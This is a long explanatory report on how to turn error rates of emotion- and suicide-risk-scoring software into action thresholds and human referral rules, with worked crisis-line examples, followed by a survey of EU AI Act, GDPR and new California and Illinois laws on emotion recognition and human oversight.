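Hiring judgments are easier to test, because the employer eventually sees how well each new employee performs. It could have the software score all applicants, hide the scores, and hire based on interviews that follow a fixed list of questions. A year later, it could check whether the software or the interviewers had better predicted performance, using ratings from supervisors who had seen neither the scores nor the interviewers' assessments. It would also have to hire some applicants whom the interviewers had ranked low, to find out which of them do well.

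## Turning error rates into thresholds and referrals

Once a fair test has measured how often a system is wrong, the service using it has to decide which scores should lead to action and which should go to a person. Suppose a crisis line's software scores 10,000 callers, 500 of whom (5%) are in danger. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, close to the figures for Kintsugi's depression software.

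### What a flag means at different base rates

The software flags 375 of the 500 callers in danger and misses the other 125. It also flags 2,375 of the 9,500 who are safe. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 375 out of 2,750, or 13.6%, so about six flags in seven are false. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

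| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | PPV | Share of unflagged callers in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 2,475 | 25 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 375 | 2,375 | 125 | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 42.9% | 7.7% |

The software has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. If half the callers were in danger, its PPV would be 75%, and researchers often test on samples with this even split. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that the high predictive values in some studies may come from this design. A real model similar to the example, reported in *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors*, had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76% for suicide attempts. Its PPV was 33.5%, which by the formula implies a base rate of about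 15%.

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of software that predicts suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. They then calculated the PPV of a flag that is ten times as common among people who later have the outcome as among those who don't. (The flag in the crisis-line example is three times as common.) The PPV would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for another episode of self-harm in those same patients.

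The reviewers concluded that such software is too inaccurate to choose who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare. A hospital that can do this doesn't need a risk threshold, but a crisis line with more callers than counsellors still has to choose whom to answer first.

The prediction period matters too, because fewer people come to harm in a day than in a year. *Suicide risk assessment* models this for patients recently discharged from psychiatric care. There would be about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction over a year, and at least 4,600 over a single day.

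### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a counsellor reviews every flag and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the caller is in danger, and her errors are independent of the software's. She keeps about 338 of the 375 correct flags and 238 of the 2,375 false ones, so 59% of the flags she keeps are correct. But she never sees the 125 people in danger whom the software missed, and she wrongly dismisses about 37 more. Her review makes the flags much more reliable, but it also raises the number of people in danger who get no response from 125 to about 162.

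| What the reviewer does | Correct flags left | False flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag unread | 375 | 2,375 | 13.6% |
| Accepts half the flags unread and reviews the rest | 356 | 1,306 | 21% |
| Reviews every flag | 338 | 238 | 59% |

If a long queue leads her to accept half the flags unread, most of the improvement disappears.

It is also optimistic to assume that the errors are independent, since the same trembling voice may mislead both the software and the counsellor. If she recognized 90% of the correct flags but rejected only half of the false ones, 22% of the remaining flags would be correct, which is about as bad as if she had left half of the flags unread.

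### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a caller is in danger, *M* the cost of missing someone in danger, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, assuming it prevents the harm. Acting is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss. If a miss is rated 100 and a false alarm 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 0.048, so the line should act even when the chance of danger is only one in twenty.

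A false alarm does more harm when the action is more intrusive. The harm may rate 5 if a counsellor phones the caller back and 50 if the police arrive at her door, as they did in Haight's case. At 50, the threshold for sending the police rises to 33%. A flag that means a 13.6% chance of danger would justify the phone call but not the police, so a service needs a separate threshold for each action.

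Acting may also fail to prevent the harm. The clinicians who responded to alerts from the chatbot Sona reached only 73 of 172 people. If acting prevented the harm in that share of cases, it would avert about 42 units of harm on average instead of 100, and the threshold for a phone call would rise to about 0.11.

Developers sometimes choose a threshold without considering how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. For the model that scored best on that measure, the threshold was 0.16, and the model found 30% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 0.16 is the right threshold only for someone who considers a missed attempt about five times as bad as a false alarm. A buyer can calculate this ratio for any product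 by dividing 1 minus the threshold by the threshold, and then ask whether anyone chose it.

### The rule for referral

The service can also refer the case to a person. Suppose a review costs 2 and the reviewer never makes a mistake. Referral is then the cheapest choice when doing nothing and acting automatically would both cost more than 2:

100*p* > 2 and 5(1 − *p*) > 2, so 0.02 < *p* < 0.60

Below 0.02, the software can leave the case alone, and above 0.60 it can act without a review. If a review cost more than about 4.8, no case would be worth referring. The approach is much older than current AI. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) cites C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on character recognition and on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases.

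In the example, flagged callers have a 13.6% chance of being in danger and unflagged callers have a 1.7% chance, so the rule refers only flagged callers. At a base rate of 20%, unflagged callers have a 7.7% chance, so the rule refers everyone.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and this changes the range. With the counsellor who is right 90% of the time, a review costs:

2 + 0.1 × 100*p* + 0.1 × 5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 9.5*p*

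The range for referral shrinks to about 0.03 to 0.17. Above 0.17, phoning everyone back has a lower expected loss than letting her dismiss one in ten of the people in danger. But if acting means sending the police, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 50, the range is about 0.07 to 0.78. Even an imperfect reviewer is worth having before an intrusive action, and the law may require one whatever the expected losses.

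Each review also keeps other callers waiting, so its burden depends on the length of the queue. In *Beyond Simulations*, the audit of the chatbot Ash, the second model read each session four times, and at first a single flag could send a session to clinicians. The clinicians couldn't keep up, so the researchers raised the requirement to three flags. This was practical, but it based the threshold on staffing rather than on the harm from a missed case.

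A low referral rate doesn't show that a system is good either. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the rate doesn't show what happens to cases after referral. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that referral creates two kinds of decision, one with the software's help and one without. Groups with little training data tend to get more uncertain scores, so referral can widen existing disparities. If people with an unfamiliar accent are referred more often and then wait longer, the rule makes the service worse for them. A service should compare referral rates, waiting times and results across groups.

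### Harms that resist a common scale

Nobody can establish that a missed suicide is exactly twenty times as bad as an unnecessary phone call. The harms also fall on different people. A caller frightened by the police gains nothing when someone else is rescued. She may also never call again, and a count of tonight's harms would not include that.

People don't have to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm if every plausible ratio leads to the same decision. If a caller has a 13.6% chance of being in danger, phoning her is better than doing nothing whenever a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 20 and a ratio of 200 would therefore both justify the call.

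Where the ratio does change the decision, a service can limit the worst error separately. Li and Yu (2026) do this for medical images in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. With advice from five clinicians, they gave each response to a melanoma a penalty: 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for a referral to dermatology, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for urgent specialist care. They also counted every melanoma sent to routine follow-up as a serious error, regardless of the penalties.

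In their test on chest X-rays, the serious error was doing nothing about an abnormal image. Adding a penalty for such errors cut them from 4.68% of abnormal cases to 0.54%, but tripled the average cost on the clinicians' own scale, from 0.39 to 1.18. A crisis line could decide to miss at most one in twenty people in danger, then look for the policy with the lowest average cost that meets this limit. The limit is still a value judgment, but callers and counsellors can debate it more easily than a cost of 100.

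### Why scores need local calibration

These rules work only if *p* is accurate for the people the service sees. In the example, the same flag means a 13.6% chance of danger on one crisis line and 2.9% on another where danger is rarer. Software that is well calibrated on the first line will overstate the risk on the second.

To check calibration, a service can group its own callers by score, follow them up and compare the average score in each group with the share who were in danger. If the scores are too extreme, a developer can use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. This brings the probabilities closer to the observed rates without changing which label ranks highest. But low scores are hard to check. If 10 of 500 callers with a score of 2% turn out to be in danger, the true rate could be from about 1% to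 4%, so a service shouldn't assume that a caller scored at 2.1% is at more risk than one scored at 1.9%.

A language model's confidence, when stated in words, needs the same check. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often it is right. Even so, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' more confident answers were more often correct, especially for models that reason before answering. But overconfidence varied by task, and confidence did not fall enough when questions got harder.

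The models also tended to round their confidence to the nearest 5%. Such a model couldn't apply a referral threshold of 2%, because it might give 0% or 5% to everyone near it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that stated confidence could not separate right from wrong answers to questions about medical images that required several steps of clinical reasoning. That study used two small models, so larger ones may do better. The paper also warns that calibration may differ between patient populations.

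### Learning to defer

A confidence score may show that the software is likely to be wrong, but not whether a counsellor would do better. A method called learning to defer trains the referral decision on the performance of both.

1. The service collects past cases with the software's answer, the counsellor's judgment and the best available evidence of what was true. The counsellor must have judged each case without seeing the software's answer.
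2. It sets a cost for each kind of error and for the counsellor's time.
3. A developer trains a model to predict, from the details of a case, whether the software or the counsellor will have the lower expected cost.
4. The system refers a new case when the counsellor's expected cost is lower.

Suppose the software is 70% sure about two messages, one sarcastic and one in a dialect that none of the counsellors knows. The counsellors are good at recognizing sarcasm. A confidence threshold would treat the two messages alike, while learning to defer could refer only the sarcastic one. That would minimize the expected error, but it wouldn't justify failing to find someone who speaks the dialect.

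The usual theoretical guarantee is consistency, which means that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, training approaches the division of cases between the software and the counsellor that has the lowest expected loss. Consistency doesn't guarantee a particular error rate from the data a service actually has. It also assumes that future callers and counsellors will resemble those in the training data. That assumption fails when the service opens a line in another language, experienced staff leave, or counsellors get tired or start copying the software. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes in reviewers.

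A plain confidence threshold may work nearly as well as learned referral. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares language models trained to decline questions with models that decline whenever their confidence is below a threshold. The trained models' apparent advantage came mostly from answering better, not from choosing better when to decline. A buyer should ask for a comparison of the two methods on the same underlying model.

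### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible labels, such as "sad or afraid", and controls how often the set leaves out the correct label. *EmoRouter* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure.

1. Choose the error rate to allow, α, and set aside *n* labeled cases that the model did not train on. Suppose α is 10% and *n* is 99.
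2. Score each case as *s* = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the correct label).
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is the 90th. Call this score *q*, and suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new case, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*, or 0.30.

If the model assigns a caller probabilities of 55% for sad, 35% for afraid and 10% for calm, it outputs the set "sad or afraid". If it assigns 85% to sad, it outputs "sad" alone. A service might accept sets with one label and refer the rest to a person.

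On average, at least 1 − α of the sets are guaranteed to contain the correct label, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets. This guarantee requires the set-aside cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning they would be equally likely to have arrived in any order.

That assumption can fail when people or settings change. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) calibrated a tumor detector on tissue images from three clinics. Coverage fell below the promised level on images from two other clinics, and also when the researchers changed the proportion of tumors. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. The assumption can also fail within one service. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that counting several coughs from one person as separate cases can make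 the stated coverage misleading. Counting ten clips from one caller as separate cases would cause the same problem.

Even when the guarantee holds, it may not protect the people most at risk. In the 10,000-person example, software that always returned "safe" would be correct for 95% of callers but miss all 500 in danger. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in skin images, where the sets covered harmless moles more often than promised and melanomas less often. Calibrating each condition or group separately can fix this, but it requires enough cases of each.

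The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to cases with a single label. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues, with two possible labels and a promised coverage of 90%, the software could return both labels for 90% of cases and a wrong single label for the other 10%. The guarantee would hold, but every case not referred to a person would be labelled wrongly. If a service wants to know how accurate the unreferred cases are, they recommend setting a confidence threshold and testing accuracy above it on separate data.

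### Tests on emotional and clinical data

Conformal prediction has met its coverage target on emotional speech when the calibration and test data were alike. In *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025), coverage stayed above the 80% target whether the researchers used 10% or 90% of the data for calibration. But the guarantee applies only to the labels observers gave, which may differ from what the speakers felt.

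Yu and colleagues used the sets to save computing time. Their system reads the transcript first, adds the sound if more than one emotion remains possible, and then adds the video. It was about as accurate as using all three at once, or better, and cut processing time by roughly 68% to 95%. The researchers note that it has no formal coverage guarantee, because they tuned its error rates on the calibration data.

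In one of the collections, 28% of the remarks got a wrong label at every stage, so adding more data could not replace referring remarks to a person. The system also accepts the model's top answer when no label is probable enough to enter the set. That may be reasonable for saving time, but a crisis line should refer such a case to a person, since the model has no good answer.

Referring the least certain cases usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) found this even on a collection the model had not trained on. Across four such tests, the model's accuracy before referral was only 50% to 62%. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) found that the classifier's ordinary confidence identified errors better than a more elaborate measure of uncertainty.

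A more elaborate measure may help a service work out why a case is uncertain. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks to label facial expressions. If all five split their probability between happiness and surprise, the face is probably ambiguous. If each network assigns a high probability to one label but the labels differ, the picture is probably unlike their training data. The system reports ambiguous faces, noting the ambiguity, and sends unfamiliar pictures to a person.

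The system often failed to separate degraded pictures from ambiguous but undamaged faces. With the threshold set to reject 70% of artificially degraded pictures, it kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 10% for a single confidence score. The single score was slightly better at avoiding errors. At the worst level of damage, one network became overconfident and its accuracy fell from 85% to 61%.

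The networks also barely detected a change to another collection of faces, although accuracy fell from 86% to about 71%. Inoshita and Ueno consider this low sensitivity a strength, because the new pictures were not very different. In a deployed service, it might be a weakness, because accuracy could fall by 15 points without a warning.

A prediction set can contain the right answer and still be unhelpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. In *Conformal Depression Prediction*, Li and Zhou (2024) worked with software that estimates depression from faces. They produced ranges of scores guaranteed to contain the true score at a chosen rate, on average across people. They also proposed a version that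 adapts the range to each person, but its guarantee for individuals is only approximate.

### Finding the people nobody flagged

None of these methods will find a caller who seems safe to the software with high confidence. Reviewing flags can't reveal how many such people there are, because the 125 missed callers are all among the 7,250 without a flag. The service has to review a random sample of those callers:

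estimated misses = unflagged callers × (number found in danger / number sampled)

If reviewers find 10 people in danger in a sample of 600, the software has missed an estimated 121 people, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 220. Given that range, if follow-up has confirmed the 375 correct flags, the software's sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 87%. These reviews also provide the low-scoring cases needed for calibration.

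In the audit of Ash, clinicians who had not seen the software's results judged that only six of 600 randomly selected sessions included suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The second model had flagged all six, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 54%.

A service can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, then weighting the results to represent everyone. The audit covered 318 sessions that the second model had flagged only once or twice in four readings, and found no at-risk user among them who had gone without crisis resources. But the service must still sample callers with very low scores, because they may include someone who hides her distress well.

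The reviewers of this sample have to be much better than 90% accurate. In a sample of 600 with 10 people in danger, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would identify 9 of them and wrongly flag 59 others. The service would then estimate more than 800 misses instead of 125. Having two reviewers work separately can reduce such errors, and asking the callers directly or following up with them later can provide evidence that the recording lacks.

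A small sample can't rule out a high error rate, even if the system makes no errors on it. Li and Yu's system made no serious errors on 42 cases of a rare skin cancer, but after correcting for the number of policies and groups they had tested, they could not rule out an error rate as high as 21.6%. Even without such a correction, software would have to be tested on 59 people in danger, and miss none of them, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in twenty. If 5% of callers are in danger, a crisis line would have to follow up about 1,200 randomly chosen callers to find 59 who are, and it would need another 59 for each group it wanted to check separately.

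## What the law forbids and where it requires a person

Some uses of these systems are illegal however accurate the software is, and others are legal only if a person takes part. In the EU, the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates how organizations use personal data. California has no single law of this kind, but on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several that restrict such systems in employment and health care. In both places, it is sometimes legal for a call centre to analyze a customer's voice but illegal to analyze the voice of the employee who answers.

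### The EU ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Recital 44, which explains the ban, cites the limited reliability, specificity and generalizability of these systems, three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse.

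The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. This limit isn't in the ban's wording but comes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The European Commission applied it to the ban in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. An employer therefore may not infer anger from an employee's typing rhythm, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring anger from what she types. The ban probably wouldn't cover software that analyzed only the transcript of her calls either. Adding notes about her trembling voice to the transcript, as Chiba and colleagues did with hotline callers, would probably bring the software under the ban.

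People can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces and voices, which is a better justification for this distinction than accuracy. Accuracy is a poor justification because language models also did badly at detecting hidden emotions in written text.

The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers treatment but not general monitoring of stress or burnout, so it doesn't allow a crisis line to score its counsellors' voices for a wellbeing program. The safety exception protects life and health, not property, so a shop can't rely on it to look for employees who seem nervous about stealing. Software that detects a tired driver doesn't need an exception, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

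The guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban also covers job applicants. A vendor might argue that the ban doesn't cover a product that measures sincerity. That argument has some basis, because the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions". It would fail if the software judged sincerity by first inferring an emotion, such as nervousness. Even if it succeeded, the Act's rules on recruitment software would still apply.

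### Customers, callers and patients

The ban doesn't cover customers, so a company may analyze their voices if it meets other conditions. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required an organization that uses emotion recognition to tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer service line that analyzes callers' mood to route their calls. The fine for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidance on Article 50 covers emotion recognition notices, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

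An organization needs a legal basis under the GDPR for the analysis, even if it gives people notice. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank used the results to decide which customers to call back first and did not properly tell callers about the analysis.

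A notice may give callers to a crisis line a reason to hide more, as the chatbot Sona's warning about phone calls does, but the law still requires the service to notify them.

Depression screening may fall outside the definition of emotion recognition, since depression is a medical condition and not a passing emotion. A clinic would then not have to give the Article 50 notice, but the screening result would be health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, and the software might count as a medical device.

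### High-risk systems

The AI Act classifies the emotion recognition systems it doesn't ban as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, test its accuracy and design it for human oversight. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

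Software that reads only text isn't emotion recognition under the Act, but it can still be high-risk under Annex III. The annex also lists systems that select job applicants, evaluate workers, classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police and ambulances. Software that uses text messages to decide who gets an ambulance first would therefore be high-risk.

Developers can't avoid this status just by having a person make the final decision. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares for an assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behavior or reliability. A system that labels callers "high risk" profiles them, so the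 exemption doesn't apply even if a person reads the label and decides what to do.

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its interpretation of Article 6 in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission states in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. A buyer should check whether that version has appeared before relying on the draft. The vendor advises keeping a file of the reasons for any classification that departs from the guidelines, because regulators will start from them.

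### What Article 14 and the GDPR require of a person

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
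- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

On the crisis line, the counsellor would need to know what the software's "high risk" label predicts and have a way to reject that label. Article 26 requires the service to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule does not cover emotion recognition.

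Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health and other sensitive data, where the organization generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

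A company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. In 2023, the Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. If counsellors answer callers in the order that software ranks them, the ranking may be the decision, even though a person answers the phone. The caller would have to show that waiting affected her significantly, which is easier to argue for a crisis line than for a clothing store.

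Article 14 applies to a high-risk system even when a person makes every decision, while Article 22 can apply to software that isn't high-risk under the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a service should check the current text. The people these laws require may not catch many errors.

### Police use in the EU

The workplace ban on emotion recognition stops a police force from using it on its own officers, but doesn't protect suspects, witnesses or travelers. The AI Act classifies polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police or border authorities use them. A system like iBorderCtrl could therefore be legal if it met the high-risk requirements and another law permitted its use.

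The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Police can't single out a man as a future robber solely because software rates him as hostile, but they might use software in a robbery inquiry that already has a witness.

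People also learn less about police systems. The duty to notify people doesn't apply when a law permits emotion recognition to detect, prevent or investigate crimes. Police must register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. A data protection directive governs police data in place of the GDPR. It prohibits purely automated decisions that seriously harm a person unless a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

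In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a general ban on AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for specific uses such as health and research. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to ban such AI in policing, border control, work and education. Negotiators dropped policing and border control from the ban in the final law.

Supporters of a full ban can cite the Act's own reasons. If the science is too weak for a job interview, it is no stronger in a police interview, and a suspect has less power to refuse than an applicant. The suspect can also lose his freedom because of an error. Because of the secrecy, outsiders are less likely to discover that the software is failing.

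The main argument against a ban is that it would stop useful applications along with dangerous ones. For example, software might alert a custody officer to a prisoner in distress. Officers will judge people's demeanor anyway, often badly, whereas the high-risk rules at least require developers to test their software and document the results.

That is a good argument for allowing welfare alerts, but lawmakers could allow those through the same medical and safety exceptions that apply at work. The argument is much weaker for lie detection. The software does poorly on unfamiliar recordings, and documenting this doesn't improve its results. Having officers make the judgment, as in the US airport program, may not help either. On current evidence, the case for banning lie detection by police is stronger than the case for regulating it.

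### California's laws on employees

Assembly Bill (AB) 1883, as enacted, forbids employers to use an AI "workplace surveillance tool" on employees to recognize, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). It also forbids them to collect neural data, meaning measurements of an employee's nervous system. The law firm Hunton says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

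Unlike the EU ban, AB 1883 covers written text. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' "communications" by means other than direct observation by a person. According to a California Legislature analysis, an early version defined emotion recognition by biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, vocal intonation and heart rate. The enacted law has no such limit, so scanning employees' chat messages for frustration will be illegal in California.

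The safety exception is less clear because the law doesn't define safety. It says the law "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety". Hunton reads this as allowing AI tools that ensure safety, and National Law Review connects it to concerns about sensors that detect distracted or tired drivers. An employer might claim that detecting anger in employees' voices prevents violence, and a court may have to decide whether the exception covers that. The law also exempts some aircraft, defense and space work under federal requirements.

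Summaries of California's AB 1883 disagree about whether employees can sue. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) reported on 4 September that they could, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that Senate amendments had removed that right. The enacted text gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also allows "an employee" to recover a penalty but doesn't set out a lawsuit for doing so. National Law Review concludes that employees have no direct right to sue under AB 1883 but may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act.

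The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and the law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted one per employee, a call centre with 300 staff would owe up to $150,000. An enforcement action can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. Even so, a large company has much less to lose than under the EU ban.

From 1 July 2027, Senate Bill (SB) 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

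Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes this as corroboration with other evidence, such as personnel files. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) is weaker because it lets the reviewer use either the data that produced the output or other relevant information. Suppose software marks an employee as rude for interrupting customers, when a delay on the phone line made her seem to interrupt. Her manager could listen to the same recordings and agree, without learning of the delay. The manager might catch an error in the software's count of interruptions, but would probably repeat any error that came from the recording itself.

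The word "primarily" is also a potential loophole because the law doesn't define it, so an employer could claim that the score was only one factor among several. SB 947 makes this harder because, once someone shows that the employer used the system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. If it did primarily rely on the system, it must give the employee a written notice with the contact details of a person who can explain more, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

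The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, which sets a $500 civil penalty per violation and does not create a right for employees to sue. A union contract can waive the law's protections if it does so explicitly and provides protections of its own. Under the two laws together, a California employer can't use AI to infer that an employee was angry, but could use it to count her interruptions and then dismiss her if a person corroborates the decision.

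### Clinical decisions and therapy

AB 1979, which Newsom signed the same day, applies to software that supports clinical decisions. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices in California must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. They also can't let AI perform on its own a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

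An April draft of AB 1979, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the output of such software. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is less strict. It protects the provider's ability to judge but doesn't require proof that she used it. A clinic could give a therapist the power to override depression scores, and she could still accept every score without reading it.

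The law covers AI that affects diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it would apply to a clinic that uses voice scores to decide which patients to see first. It may not apply to an independent crisis line, unless the line counts as one of the listed health providers.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or rejecting the output of such software. It would also have stopped developers and others from avoiding liability by blaming a clinician for not overriding the software. He objected that the bill's "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. A therapist in California will therefore have a legally protected role in the decision, but not AB 2575's specific protections when she disagrees with the software.

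Newsom also vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy. It had passed its final votes by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill would have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI emotion detection, along with diagnoses, treatment plans and decisions about whom to treat first. Holland & Knight report that Newsom thought its definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools never meant to replace psychotherapy.

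Illinois went further than SB 903 would have. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, forbids licensed professionals to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use AI-generated treatment plans that they have reviewed and approved. But the act forbids them to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if they review the results. This ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover a transcript as well as a voice. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. The act exempts peer support and religious counselling, so a volunteer support group may be able to use software that a therapist can't.

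Other states have set different limits. A 2025 Nevada law bars licensed providers from using AI in direct mental health care but lets them use it for administrative work. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. A therapist who sees clients by video in several states should check the law where each client is, because reviewing the AI's output herself won't make emotion detection legal in every state.

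### One tool, three groups of people

Suppose a company buys software that detects anger and distress in voices. It wants to use the software to coach call-centre staff, decide which callers to answer first and assess job applicants.

| Whose voice the software analyzes | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre staff | Illegal, except for medical or safety reasons | Illegal from 1 January 2027, with exceptions for safety and some federal work |
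| Callers | Legal with notice and a legal basis under the GDPR; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 | AB 1883 doesn't protect callers, but state law generally requires their consent to record confidential calls |
| Job applicants | Illegal on the Commission's reading of the ban | AB 1883 and SB 947 don't protect applicants, but discrimination, privacy and lie-detector laws may |

Job applicants in California have protections outside the two new employment laws. State civil rights rules treat software that analyzes an applicant's voice or facial expressions as a possible source of discrimination on grounds such as disability, and may require the employer to offer an alternative. From 1 January 2027, state privacy rules will require many businesses to notify applicants when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment in hiring. Under those rules, a person counts as involved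 only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

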